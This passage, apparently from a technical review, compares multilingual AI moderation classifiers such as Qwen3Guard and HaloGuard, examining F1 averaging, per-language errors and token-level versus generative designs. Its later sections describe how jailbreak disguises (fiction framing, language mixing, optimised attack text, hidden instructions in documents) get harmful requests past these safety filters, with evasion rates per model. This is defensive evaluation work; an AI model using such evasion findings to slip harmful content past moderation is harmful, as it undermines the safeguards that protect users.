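Tests written by native speakers fill part of this gap. Sabadin and colleagues point to Multilingual HateCheck, for which native-speaking experts wrote pairs of hateful and harmless messages in ten languages, and to AfriHate, which contains labelled text in 15 African languages. These are better evidence about local language than translated tests, but they cover only hate speech and abuse, and a moderation model has to recognise many other harms. Ideally, an operator would use a translated test to compare languages and a locally written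 one to see what the translated test misses.

### How averages mislead

An average can hide a language in which the model barely works. Suppose a model has an average F1 of 84 across 30 languages. It may score 84 in every one of them, or it may score 85 in 29 and 55 in the last:

(29 × 85 + 55) / 30 = 84

The Qwen report gives one combined figure for 30 of its RTP-LX languages and another for eight of the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, so a reader can't tell how well the model performs in each of those languages.

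The average score can also rise when most languages improve but the worst-performing ones do not. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages and found that the more capable systems were better at separating hateful from harmless messages in nine languages, while performance in Arabic and Hindi in Latin script stayed near chance.

F1 scores are hard to average for another reason. As with the test sets compared earlier, F1 depends on the share of harmful items. Take three languages with 1,000 test prompts each:

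| Language | Harmful prompts | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 80% | 10% | 84.2 |
| B | 100 | 80% | 10% | 59.3 |
| C | 900 | 70% | 30% | 80.8 |

The model works equally well in languages A and B, but its F1 score is 25 points lower in B because B's test has fewer harmful prompts. Its score in C is far higher than in B, although it misses more harmful prompts in C and makes three times as many false alarms per safe prompt. If C's test had 500 harmful prompts, its F1 score would be 70.0. The three scores average 74.8, which is not a good description of the model's performance in any of these languages.

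PolyGuardPrompts largely avoids this problem because its translations keep the original labels. RTP-LX doesn't avoid it entirely, because annotators labelled each language separately and the share of toxic prompts can vary between languages.

A false positive rate doesn't have this weakness, but it can be misleading on its own. A model that can't process a language may flag nothing in it and so have a false positive rate of zero. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handles worst can appear to be the most fairly treated when only false positives are counted. Reporting both recall and the false positive rate for each language would avoid both problems.

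They also want evaluations to report the gap between the best- and worst-served languages as a main result. This is sensible, but the measured gap tends to be larger than the true one because chance affects the best and worst scores. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in all 17 languages, and each language has its own 100-item test. Each measured score then has a standard error of four points, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest is about 14 points, even though the true gap is zero. With 1,725 items per language, the expected gap would still be about 3.5 points. Sabadin and colleagues warn that the usual way of calculating the gap's margin of error is also unreliable.

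### Separating a hard prompt from a hard language

When a model gets a Thai prompt wrong, the cause may be that the prompt is difficult in any language or that the model is weak in Thai. Item-response models, which come from educational testing, offer a way to separate the two. They estimate how difficult each exam question is and how able each student is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. With translated prompts, a term for the language can be added. If p is the chance of a correct answer, then

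log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d − l

where a is the ability of the model under test, d is the difficulty of the prompt, and l is the extra difficulty of the language, with English set at zero. For a model with an ability of 2 and a language difficulty of 0.8 for Thai, the chances of a correct answer would be:

| | English | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt (d = −1) | 95% | 90% |
| Hard prompt (d = 1) | 73% | 55% |

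Thai is equally difficult in both rows, but it lowers the score by 5 points on the easy prompt and 18 on the hard one. A test of easy prompts would therefore show a smaller raw gap between the languages than a test of hard ones. The item-response estimate is meant to remove this dependence on the prompts.

This method only works if the languages share prompts and several models answer each prompt. PolyGuardPrompts would suit it well, but BabelSafe would not because each language has its own prompts, so a low score could mean either that the prompts are harder or that the language is.

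The model also helps find bad translations. If most systems get a prompt right in 16 languages but wrong in Japanese, and the gap is larger than the general difficulty of Japanese predicts, a Japanese speaker should check the prompt. The translation may be wrong, or the prompt may mean something different in Japanese. Checking such prompts would be a better use of a small budget than checking 50 random ones.

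Researchers can apply the same method to chatbots by recording whether they refuse harmful prompts, but the estimated difficulty of a language would not apply directly to moderation models. A chatbot can recognise a harmful request in Thai and answer it anyway, or refuse because it didn't understand the request, whereas a moderation model only has to label the text. The list of suspect prompts should apply to both, since a mistranslated prompt is a faulty test item for either kind of model.

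A moderation test also needs safe prompts, which a study of refusals to harmful requests leaves out. If a model is more lenient in Thai, harmful prompts will look harder to classify in Thai and safe ones easier, and a lower threshold could correct most of the difference. If the model understands Thai poorly, both kinds will tend to look harder, and changing the threshold won't fix the problem. An operator could tell which problem the model has by estimating the language's difficulty separately for harmful and safe prompts.

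## How the two designs perform across languages

The Qwen team ran both forms of Qwen3Guard on RTP-LX, the set of mostly toxic prompts, in 40 language versions. At 8 billion parameters, the generative form has an average F1 of 85.0 and the token-level form 82.7. Strict mode beats loose mode in every language, so picking the better mode for each language gives the same scores as using strict mode throughout.

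These are the strict-mode scores in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, followed by the generative form's lead at each size (negative where the token-level form is ahead):

| | Generative, 8B | Token-level, 8B | Lead at 8B | Lead at 4B | Lead at 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 | 92.6 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Spanish | 88.9 | 89.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 3.5 |
| French | 90.8 | 91.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
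| Italian | 88.0 | 88.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| Russian | 91.9 | 90.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Indonesian | 75.3 | 75.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| Korean | 86.2 | 83.1 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Arabic | 88.4 | 81.2 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Japanese | 91.3 | 83.9 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| Chinese | 90.6 | 80.0 | 10.6 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| Other 30 (average) | 83.9 | 81.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 10.7 |

At the two larger model sizes, the generative and token-level classifiers score within two points of each other in the five European languages and Indonesian. In Chinese and Japanese, the token-level classifier scores well below the generative one at every size. Both read the complete prompt, so missing context can't explain this gap.

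On the three Chinese prompt sets compared earlier, the token-level form averaged 81.9 in strict mode at 8 billion parameters, against 81.5 for the generative form, so it isn't generally weak in Chinese either. The gap seems specific to the insults, threats and slurs in RTP-LX, and it probably comes mostly from toxic prompts the model failed to flag. If two-thirds of the Chinese prompts are toxic, a model that flagged every prompt would score 80. A model that caught every toxic prompt could therefore score that low only by flagging every safe prompt too.

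The smallest token-level model trails the generative form by 10.7 points in the other 30 languages, a gap that almost disappears at 4 billion parameters. Its published average is 64.4, compared with 74.8 for the generative form, although its scores for individual languages average 65.8. One possible explanation for the gap, which the Qwen team didn't test, is that a small backbone represents the same idea less consistently across languages, so a new head trained on about 17 languages transfers poorly to the rest.

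Indonesian has the lowest score of the ten named languages, although it has more safety training data than French or Spanish. Both 8-billion-parameter forms score about 75 on it, and PolyGuard's 7-billion-parameter model scores 74.6. Since three models trained in different ways get nearly the same low score, the most likely cause is the Indonesian prompts or their labels.

Zhao and colleagues found no gain from size when they ran the three generative Qwen3Guard models on RTP-LX. The F1 scores were 0.80, 0.78 and 0.79, from smallest to largest, whereas the Qwen team found a gain of ten points. Zhao and colleagues also report 0.96 for PolyGuard, which averages 80.9 in the Qwen team's test. The two teams probably used different languages or prompts, and may have run Qwen3Guard in different modes, so comparisons between the two papers are not very informative.

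### How much the threshold matters

Switching from strict to loose mode changes the scores far more than switching designs. For the 8-billion-parameter models:

| | Generative, strict | Generative, loose | Token-level, strict | Token-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 | 74.8 | 92.6 | 70.1 |
| Spanish | 88.9 | 77.4 | 89.1 | 78.1 |
| Japanese | 91.3 | 53.9 | 83.9 | 56.8 |
| Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 | 81.2 | 45.3 |
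| Other 30 (average) | 83.9 | 43.9 | 81.9 | 52.0 |

Loose mode lowers the generative form's score by 17 points in English and by 40 in the other 30 languages. It also reverses the ranking, with the token-level form averaging about 55 across all 40 language versions and the generative form about 49. The reversal appears only at 8 billion parameters, so it has more to do with where these two models set the boundary between "controversial" and "unsafe" than with the designs.

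An F1 score and a precision together determine recall:

R = F1 × P / (2P − F1)

Most RTP-LX prompts are toxic, so precision on it should be high. In loose mode, the generative form has an F1 of 43.9 in the 30 languages other than English, which implies a recall of 28% if every prompt it flags is toxic and 30% if 80% are. It therefore catches fewer than one in three toxic prompts in those languages, compared with at least 60% in English. It must be labeling many prompts that it would call "unsafe" in English as "controversial" or "safe" in the other languages.

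An operator that chose loose mode after testing it in English would get a much more lenient filter in other languages. RTP-LX can't show how much safe text strict mode, the apparent remedy, would wrongly flag. If 80% of the prompts in a language are toxic, a filter that flags every prompt scores 88.9, which is higher than either form's average on the other 30 languages. A test with more safe text might show that strict mode flags a lot of ordinary speech.

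### Responses in 17 languages

On PolyGuardPrompts, the Qwen team tested responses translated from the same English set, which makes the languages easier to compare. The published averages at 8 billion parameters are 77.6 for the generative form and 75.8 for the token-level form. Using strict mode throughout gives 77.2 and 74.9. Loose mode changes either average by less than a point, a much smaller effect than on RTP-LX.

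Separating English from the other 16 languages gives these strict-mode averages, with the generative form first:

| | English | Other 16 languages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 75.7 / 76.1 | 73.8 / 70.3 |
| 4 billion | 79.3 / 76.1 | 77.6 / 74.9 |
| 8 billion | 78.4 / 76.6 | 77.1 / 74.8 |

The smallest token-level model again does worse outside English, scoring slightly above the generative version in English but 3.5 points below it in other languages. At the larger sizes, the token-level version trails by about the same amount in English as in other languages, so the performance lost by judging unfinished text doesn't seem to depend much on the language.

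Japanese and Korean may be exceptions. The token-level form trails by nearly six points in both at 0.6 billion parameters, and by 3.9 points in Japanese and 3.3 in Korean at 8 billion. Both languages put the verb, and often the negation, at the end of a clause, so an unfinished sentence can stay ambiguous for longer than in English. That might hurt a classifier that judges a response before it is complete, but this is an inference. The 4-billion-parameter results don't support it, since the gap is 2.2 points in Japanese and 3.1 in Korean, compared with 3.2 in English. Some of these differences could also be chance, because there are only about 285 harmful responses per language.

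### Which errors grow outside English

Models that do well in English can miss most toxic prompts in another language. WildGuard scores 93.9 on the English prompts in RTP-LX and 17.3 on the Arabic ones, and NVIDIA's NemoGuard falls from 95.4 to 21.1. By the formula above, WildGuard catches about 10% of the toxic Arabic prompts and NemoGuard about 12%.

Llama Guard 3 also has a low average on RTP-LX, 46.6, but language explains little of it. It scores 50.0 in English and 46.0 in the other 30 languages, so it misses around two-thirds of the toxic prompts in both. Many of these insults probably don't count as unsafe under its policy. Comparing a model's scores with its English score distinguishes poor understanding of a language from a mismatch between the model's policy and the labels.

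RTP-LX has too few safe prompts to show whether false alarms grow as well. Lenin and colleagues give both error rates for HaloGuard 2.0-Poly, the multilingual version of their token-level classifier, on PolyGuardPrompts responses:

| | Safe responses flagged | Harmful responses missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% | 87.1 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.2% | 5.8% | 85.5 |
| Arabic | 6.2% | 7.4% | 82.7 |
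| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 6.0% | 7.5% | 83.1 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% | 64.2 |

The model misses more harmful responses and wrongly flags more safe ones in Hindi than in English, and misses increase by the larger factor. Each language has 1,709 responses, about 284 of them harmful. In English, the model misses 13 harmful responses and flags 67 safe ones. In Hindi, it misses about 63 and flags about 182 safe ones, so 45% of its Hindi flags are wrong.

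Both error rates rise, so the model must be worse at telling harmful Hindi responses from safe ones. Changing the threshold alone would lower one error rate and raise the other.

Poor translation of the test data is an unlikely cause, because Kumar and colleagues' annotators rated the Hindi translations highest. Translated training data carries a separate risk, since an example that loses its harmful meaning but keeps its "unsafe" label trains a model to flag harmless text. Ant Group rechecks each translated training example for *SingGuard* against the same policy and discards those whose intent no longer fits. HaloGuard 2.0-Poly was trained on PolyGuardMix, whose translations keep the labels of their English originals.

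HaloGuard 2.0-Poly averages 81.1 across eight languages, including Hindi and Thai, but scores 64.2 in Hindi. The Qwen team's combined figure for the same eight languages could hide a similar weakness.

### HaloGuard 2.0-Poly's score on familiar data

Averaged over all 17 languages, HaloGuard 2.0-Poly has an F1 of 83.1 on these responses, with only 0.8 billion parameters. The best Qwen3Guard model, the generative one with 4 billion parameters, scores 5.0 points lower, and the best token-level Qwen3Guard model scores 7.3 points lower.

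The model's training makes the comparison unfair. Lenin and colleagues first trained it on about 1.06 million responses from PolyGuardMix, the companion to the test set. None of the test's prompt–response pairs appears in PolyGuardMix, but the researchers then corrected the model, as they had the English version, with new training examples generated from its errors on that test.

The model scored 64.9 before the correction. The correction cut its misses from 1,531 to 360 and its false alarms from 1,999 to 1,482, a much larger gain than the English version got from the same method. Some of that improvement may carry over to other text, but some may only reflect this test's definition of harmful. A reasonable guess for the score on new data is between 64.9 and 83.1, a range too wide to rank the model against Qwen3Guard.

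Before the correction, HaloGuard scored 1.9 points lower than PolyGuard's smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters and scored 66.8. Both were trained on PolyGuardMix, but the PolyGuard model reads the complete response. The 1.9-point gap is close to the usual gap between Qwen3Guard's two forms, though the backbones differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

### Rules from each country

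BabelSafe tests prompts and responses based on AI rules from 13 countries and regions. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 existing moderation models on it, but no token-level ones, so it can't settle which design works better across languages. It does show how far a fixed policy can fall short. These are the shares of harmful items that some of the models caught, with the false positive rate on safe seed prompts in the last column:

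| | Seed prompts | Refined prompts | Responses | Safe seed prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 44% | 4% | 3% | 6% |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 67% | 21% | 24% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 46% | 47% | 45% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 94% | 72% | 44% | 27% |

Harmful seed prompts break a rule openly, while harmful refined prompts disguise the violation in official or professional wording. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 flags safe and harmful seed prompts equally often, which is no better than guessing. Qwen3Guard-Gen rarely flags safe text but misses almost all of the harmful refined prompts.

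Qwen3Guard's results on BabelSafe probably depend more on the rules being tested than on language. Some BabelSafe rules cover company conduct, such as deploying an AI system without required oversight or hiding a label that content is AI-generated. Qwen3Guard's policy has no category for such conduct, and unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, the model didn't receive the relevant rule.

In an experiment with BabelGuard-7B, which they trained on BabelSafe, Zhao and colleagues left a tenth of the rules out of the first stage of training and then tested the model on items about those rules. It caught 56% of the harmful refined prompts without the rule in its input and 72% with it. Supplying the rule also lowered the false positive rate from 6% to 4%, so the model hadn't simply become stricter.

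BabelGuard-7B is the only model with a separate score for each language. After full training, its F1 ranges from 0.95 to 0.99 on seed prompts, from 0.88 to 0.93 on refined prompts and from 0.62 to 0.68 on responses. English has no consistent advantage, scoring 0.96, 0.92 and 0.66. The similar scores suggest that a model can learn different countries' rules about equally well, although its training examples followed the same templates. BabelSafe also leaves out Hindi and Thai, the two languages where HaloGuard did worst.

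The low recall on responses is partly a problem with the labels. Individual native speakers agreed with BabelSafe's labels on 88.1% of seed prompts but only 72.6% of responses, and many of the responses counted as misses are ones that people also disagree about.

### Dialects and mixed languages

A model's score for a whole language can hide how it treats particular speakers of that language. Sabadin and colleagues distinguish over-flagging, when a system flags people's ordinary speech as harmful, from under-protection, when it misses harm aimed at them. They argue that both errors come from judging a message by its vocabulary instead of by what the speaker is using it to do.

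The best evidence of over-flagging comes from English. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the annotators, who rated fewer of these tweets offensive when told the likely dialect. English has more training data than any other language, so more data alone may not fix such errors.

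Reclaimed slurs are another example. In a 2021 test by Röttger and colleagues, four systems correctly allowed only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences containing them, although they had little trouble with ordinary swearing. Those systems are old, and newer models may do better on these English examples.

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues tested five newer systems, including two current multilingual moderation models. They measured how well each system ranked hateful messages above harmless ones that looked similar, and compared the result with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The systems fell reliably short of the native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. Even the more capable systems stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew with capability.

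For one of the five systems, the same language had the highest rate of harmless messages flagged and the highest rate of harmful messages missed. Adjusting the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, as with HaloGuard's errors in Hindi.

Judging tokens as they arrive could make over-flagging worse. When a reclaimed slur comes early in a sentence, a token-level classifier has to score it before seeing the words that show it is friendly, while a generative classifier that waits for the whole message can take those words into account. This is an inference from the two designs, and checking it would require testing both on the same messages containing reclaimed slurs. SalamahBench doesn't compare the two designs in Arabic because it includes only the generative form of Qwen3Guard.

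Many people also mix languages within a message. Zhao and colleagues tested models on MultiJail, which contains 315 unsafe prompts in English and nine other languages, and on CSRT, which contains 315 prompts that mix languages. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen had an F1 of 0.77 on MultiJail and 0.56 on CSRT. If every item in both sets is harmful, its recall was 63% and 39%, respectively. PolyGuard had an F1 of 0.78 on MultiJail and 0.81 on CSRT, so mixing languages doesn't lower every model's score. HaloGuard 2.0-Poly may perform poorly on such text, since each of its training examples is in a single language.

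### When one language needs more tokens

Tokens usually cover less text in less common languages or scripts than in English, because tokenizers keep many common English words whole and split words in those languages into smaller pieces. The consequences for moderation described here are inferences from how the models work, since neither the Qwen team nor Lenin and colleagues measured them.

Both designs process more tokens when a language needs more tokens for the same text, but the increase can be larger for a generative classifier. Suppose an answer takes 256 tokens in English and 640 in another language. A token-level classifier processes 2.5 times as many tokens in the other language. A generative classifier that rereads the answer after every 32 tokens goes from 1,152 tokens to 6,720, or 5.8 times as many, because it also makes more checks. Checking every 80 tokens in the other language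 would place the checks at the same points in the text as in English and reduce the total to 2,880, or 2.5 times the English total.

A token-level classifier can also fall behind the chatbot. HaloGuard 2.0 can follow 64 simultaneous responses at about 42 tokens a second each. If the chatbot splits text into the same tokens as the classifier, a language that needs more tokens slows both of them, and the classifier keeps up as well as it does in English. If each chatbot token becomes 2.5 classifier tokens, the limit drops to about 17 chatbot tokens a second. Processing several tokens in one pass would mostly solve this problem.

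Long answers are also harder to cover. HaloGuard was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, so it scores a longer response in two windows, one at the start and one at the end, which together cover roughly 4,000 tokens. In a language that needs 2.5 times as many tokens as English, the two windows hold only as much text as 1,600 tokens of English, and harmful text in the middle of a long answer could fall between them.

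#### What two tokens cover

Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response only when two consecutive tokens look harmful. In English, the second token is often a new word, which gives the model a little more evidence. In a language with many tokens per word, both tokens can be pieces of the same word. If the model misinterprets the word, it will probably misclassify both pieces.

In the extreme case, every word has at least two pieces and the model gives all the pieces of a word the same score. Debouncing then prevents no false alarms. If each word in a safe 200-word answer had an independent 0.1% chance of being misread, the answer would have an 18% chance of a false alarm, the same as for 200 English tokens without debouncing. But two short tokens take up less text, so the model can stop a harmful answer slightly sooner.

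HaloGuard 2.0-Poly flags an answer only if three consecutive tokens score at least 0.675, which gives somewhat more protection against a single misread word. However, it can't flag an answer of one or two tokens. A harmful one-word answer might therefore go unflagged in English but be long enough to flag in a language where the tokenizer splits the equivalent word into three tokens.

The results so far show little evidence of a large effect. The token-level form's biggest losses in Chinese, Japanese and Arabic are on prompts, which it scores once, at the end, without debouncing. On responses, where it does use debouncing, the 8-billion-parameter model trails the generative form by 1.1 F1 points in Chinese and 1.2 in Arabic, less than the 1.8 in English. But a modest rise in false alarms could easily go unnoticed in F1 scores. A better test would compare false positive rates on the same safe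 responses in several languages, first when a flag requires two tokens and then when it requires two whole words.

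## How the two designs hold up against jailbreak-style inputs

A user can word a harmful request so that a chatbot answers what it would otherwise refuse, for instance by presenting it as part of a story. The same wording can get the request past a moderation model. Three kinds of test bear on this, and a good result on one doesn't carry over to the next:

| Test | What the moderation model receives | Examples |
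|---|---|---|
| Plain harm | Openly harmful requests | HarmBench prompts, SimpleSafetyTests, MultiJail |
| Fixed disguises | Harmful requests in a misleading frame, the same for every model | Part of WildGuardTest, WildJailbreak, the attack part of SALAD-Bench, CSRT |
| Adapted attacks | Inputs that someone revises until this particular model lets them through | Red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker |

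HarmBench was built to test chatbots against attacks, but the prompts from it that moderation models classify are mostly plain requests. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025), the paper on ServiceNow's moderation model, lists them among ordinary safety tests. In strict mode, the two larger sizes of both the generative and token-level forms of Qwen3Guard score between 99.4 and 100 on these prompts. Even the smallest token-level model scores 97.2, missing about one prompt in 18. Both designs can therefore recognise an open request for help with something harmful, but these scores don't measure how well they handle a disguised one.

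MultiJail belongs in the first row despite its name, because the only disguise in its prompts is the language.

### Disguised prompts in fixed test sets

Both forms of Qwen3Guard have scores on WildGuardTest, which mixes direct prompts with disguised ones. These are the strict-mode F1 scores in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, with the generative form first:

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
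|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 87.7 / 87.1 | 85.6 / 88.6 | 88.9 / 87.5 |
| Chinese prompts | 84.8 / 83.4 | 87.0 / 85.5 | 88.0 / 85.3 |
| English responses | 76.3 / 76.3 | 79.5 / 76.4 | 78.9 / 77.0 |
| Chinese responses | 75.4 / 74.8 | 76.6 / 75.0 | 77.7 / 77.2 |

On jailbreak-style inputs, the generative classifier leads by about one point on average, slightly less than usual. The token-level classifier scores clearly higher only on English prompts at 4 billion parameters, where the generative classifier's score is doubtful, as discussed earlier.

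These scores cover the whole set, so they could hide a serious weakness on disguised prompts. Suppose half of the harmful prompts are disguised. A model with 90% precision that catches 99% of the plain ones and 75% of the disguised ones has an F1 of 88.5, the same as a model with equal precision that catches 87% of both. Separate results for plain and disguised prompts would show whether either form of Qwen3Guard has this weakness.

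#### Detecting an attack and detecting harm

Kasundra and colleagues tested a wider range of attack sets, but only on models that read the complete text. Their own 8-billion-parameter model, AprielGuard, gives every input two labels, one for whether the content is harmful and one for whether the user is trying to manipulate the chatbot. For example, a plain request for bomb-making instructions is harmful but not an attack, whereas trying to override a chatbot's instructions just to make it say hello is a harmless attack.

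They combined 11 test sets for harmful content and 10 for attacks. The results without written reasoning, except for gpt-oss-safeguard, which always reasons, were:

| | Harmful content: recall | False positive rate | Attacks: recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B, strict | 94% | 18% | 41% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 86% | 14% | 44% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 67% | 6% | 48% | 6% |
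| IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 90% | 15% | 81% | 12% |
| AprielGuard, 8B | 89% | 11% | 92% | 11% |

The attack sets test whether a model recognises an attempt at manipulation, and some of those attempts ask for nothing harmful, so Qwen3Guard's 59% miss rate doesn't show that it misses 59% of disguised harmful requests. On Gandalf, a set of prompts from a game in which players try to override a chatbot's instructions, Qwen3Guard-Gen flags 2% in loose mode and 69% in strict mode. It must be labelling about two-thirds of the prompts "controversial", which is a reasonable label for an attack without harmful content.

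Two of Qwen3Guard-Gen's scores seem to reflect a mismatch of formats. The model has an F1 of 0.01 on the attack labels of both WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, although it scores 88.9 on the harm labels of WildGuardTest prompts. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak are the only attack sets that Kasundra and colleagues list as conversations. The Qwen team's policy has a "jailbreak" category, but only for prompts. If the model was judging the chatbot's reply in these conversations, it could not report an attack in the user's message.

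The attack part of SALAD-Bench is more informative, because its 4,991 prompts are safety-test questions disguised in various ways. Qwen3Guard-Gen in strict mode flagged 56% of them, and AprielGuard flagged 96%. The different labels may still explain part of the gap, but Qwen3Guard-Gen's 56% recall is far below its near-perfect results on plain requests.

Having the models write out their reasoning didn't help them detect attacks. AprielGuard's recall was 92% without reasoning and 91% with it. Granite Guardian 3.3's recall fell from 81% to 69% with reasoning, while its false positive rate stayed at 12%.

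#### Harmless prompts in the same disguises

A model could do well on these sets by learning to flag every prompt that uses certain frames, such as role-play. To rule this out, a test needs harmless prompts in similar frames. For example, an operator won't want to block a history question asked within a role-play.

WildJailbreak's evaluation set has 2,000 harmful jailbreak-style prompts but only 210 harmless ones. If the harmless prompts count as negatives, flagging everything gives a precision of 90.5% and an F1 of 95.0. AprielGuard scores 96 on this set and a small Granite Guardian model scores 95. A score of 96 could mean that a model caught all 2,000 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 167 harmless ones, or that it missed 140 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged only 15 harmless ones, a difference that would matter a great deal to an operator.

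*AprielGuard* is inconsistent about how to label a harmless request written like a jailbreak. The paper lists "safe and adversarial" as one of its four types of content, but its instructions for generating explanations in the training data say that a manipulative request for something harmless is not an attack. A model trained on both rules would get conflicting signals about the prompts that distinguish a good detector from one that flags too much.

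### Disguises in other languages

Kasundra and colleagues translated their harm and attack sets into French, Canadian French, German, Japanese, Dutch, Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Italian. AprielGuard's F1 stayed close to its English level in all except Japanese, where it dropped slightly. All of these languages have plenty of text online, and AprielGuard was the only model in the comparison. Machine translation may also have made some attacks easier to recognise, since it tends to smooth out the odd spelling and wordplay that may disguise them.

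Mixing languages within a prompt, as CSRT does, is a disguise in itself. Converting the F1 scores from Zhao and colleagues to recall as before gives:

| | MultiJail | CSRT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 63% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 67% | 46% |
| DuoGuard, 1.5B | 41% | 27% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 46% | 44% |
| NVIDIA's multilingual guard, 8B | 74% | 65% |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 64% | 68% |

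The two sets contain different prompts, so the drop from one column to the next isn't due only to mixing. But the models differ too much for harder prompts alone to explain it. PolyGuard and NVIDIA's model, both trained on safety data in many languages, hold up much better than Qwen3Guard. Larger versions of Qwen3Guard do little better than small ones, and its 0.6-billion-parameter version catches 37% of the mixed prompts, almost as many as the largest.

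Neither set includes a false positive rate. PolyGuard and NVIDIA's model flagged more of BabelSafe's safe seed prompts than Qwen3Guard-Gen did, so some of their better recall on mixed prompts may come from being stricter. Strictness can't explain the whole difference in recall, because gpt-oss-safeguard flagged even more of the safe prompts and still did poorly on CSRT.

BabelSafe's attack-enhanced prompts fall between a fixed disguise and an adapted attack, because Zhao and colleagues optimised the added text to get past moderation models but gave every model the same prompts.

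| | Harmful, professional wording | Harmful, with attack text added | Harmless, professional wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 21% | 8% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 72% | 43% | 0% |
| BabelGuard, 1.5B | 57% | 52% | 5% |
| BabelGuard, 7B | 97% | 92% | 19% |

The figures are the shares of prompts that each model flagged. The attack text explains little of Qwen3Guard's 3%, because the model already missed nearly all of these requests without it. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is more worrying because the added text cut its recall by 29 points, even though the model received the relevant rule with each prompt and made almost no false alarms.

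BabelGuard performs almost as well on jailbreak-style inputs, but Zhao and colleagues trained it on attack prompts made in the same way as the test prompts. A version trained without a tenth of the rules caught 48% of the attack prompts about those rules, and 70% when it was given the relevant rule. The test set also has no harmless prompts with the attack text added, so a model could score well by treating that text as a warning sign. This would stop working if an attacker wrote the text differently.

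None of these multilingual attack results covers a token-level classifier. Both designs read the full prompt, so there is little reason to expect a large difference between them on prompts.

### Checking the answer instead of the request

A jailbreak can disguise the request, but the user still wants a usable answer. If a fictional frame gets the chatbot to write working instructions, those instructions are visible in the response, however innocent the request looked. The Qwen team's policy reflects this by classifying responses only by the harm in them.

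Lenin and colleagues also describe cases in which the user's message contains nothing harmful to detect. A conversation can escalate slowly, or the chatbot can pick up a hidden instruction from a web page or document that it reads for the user. Catching these cases from the prompt would require predicting the chatbot's answer, which a check on the answer can examine directly.

The argument supports either design, since a generative classifier can check a finished answer just as well.

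Harmful answers to disguised prompts can be hard to recognise. On WildGuardTest, the prompt classifier HaloGuard 1.0 has an F1 score of 95.9 on prompts, while HaloGuard 2.0 scores 71.9 on responses. The small share of harmful responses lowers F1 but explains less than half of the gap, since HaloGuard 2.0 would still score only about 80 with the same error rates and an even split of safe and harmful responses. Lenin and colleagues conclude that the prompts in this set are easy to flag but the harmful responses are hard to catch.

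One reason may be that a response classifier also reads the prompt. Framing a request as fiction can make the answer look like fiction too, and a model that judges the response largely by its prompt would be especially easy to mislead.

#### Two layers together

An application that checks both prompts and responses gives a harmful exchange two chances to fail. Across its test sets, HaloGuard 1.0 misses 9.5% of harmful prompts, and HaloGuard 2.0 misses 19.5% of harmful responses. If the misses were independent, the share of harmful exchanges that got past both would be

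0.095 × 0.195 = 1.9%

The two models' failures probably aren't independent, because a subtle request tends to get a subtle answer and both models follow the same written policy, so they share its gaps. If the second model missed every exchange that the first missed, the share missed by both would be 9.5%. Lenin and colleagues list a joint test of the two models as future work, which would show where the real share lies between 9.5% and the figure for independent failures.

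False alarms add up in the same way. One model wrongly flags 4.3% of safe prompts and the other wrongly flags 14.3% of safe responses, so if their errors are independent, about 18% of safe exchanges would trigger at least one of them. Ordinary traffic should produce far fewer false alarms, because these test sets contain many deliberately difficult safe examples.

### The CARE experiment

The Qwen team's experiment with CARE, the system that revises flagged answers, is a direct test of checking the answer. It appears to use WildJailbreak, since the scores of the unprotected chatbot are identical to those in the reinforcement learning experiment, which did. In that experiment Qwen3Guard-Gen supplied the safety reward, so each form of Qwen3Guard has a result, although they do different jobs:

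| Share of answers rated safe | Qwen3-4B alone | With Qwen3Guard-Stream in CARE | After training with Qwen3Guard-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, larger Qwen model as judge | 47.5% | 85.7% | 86.5% |
| No reasoning, WildGuard as judge | 64.7% | 95.7% | 98.1% |
| With reasoning, larger Qwen model as judge | 43.8% | 72.0% | 83.4% |
| With reasoning, WildGuard as judge | 59.0% | 88.9% | 97.4% |

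These results support checking answers. The disguised prompts drew an unsafe answer from the chatbot more than half the time, by the stricter judge's count. Checking the answers removed almost three-quarters of the unsafe ones with reasoning off and half of them with reasoning on. The larger Qwen model isn't a fully independent judge, because a closely related model helped label Qwen3Guard-Stream's training data. But WildGuard, which comes from another developer, shows a similar improvement.

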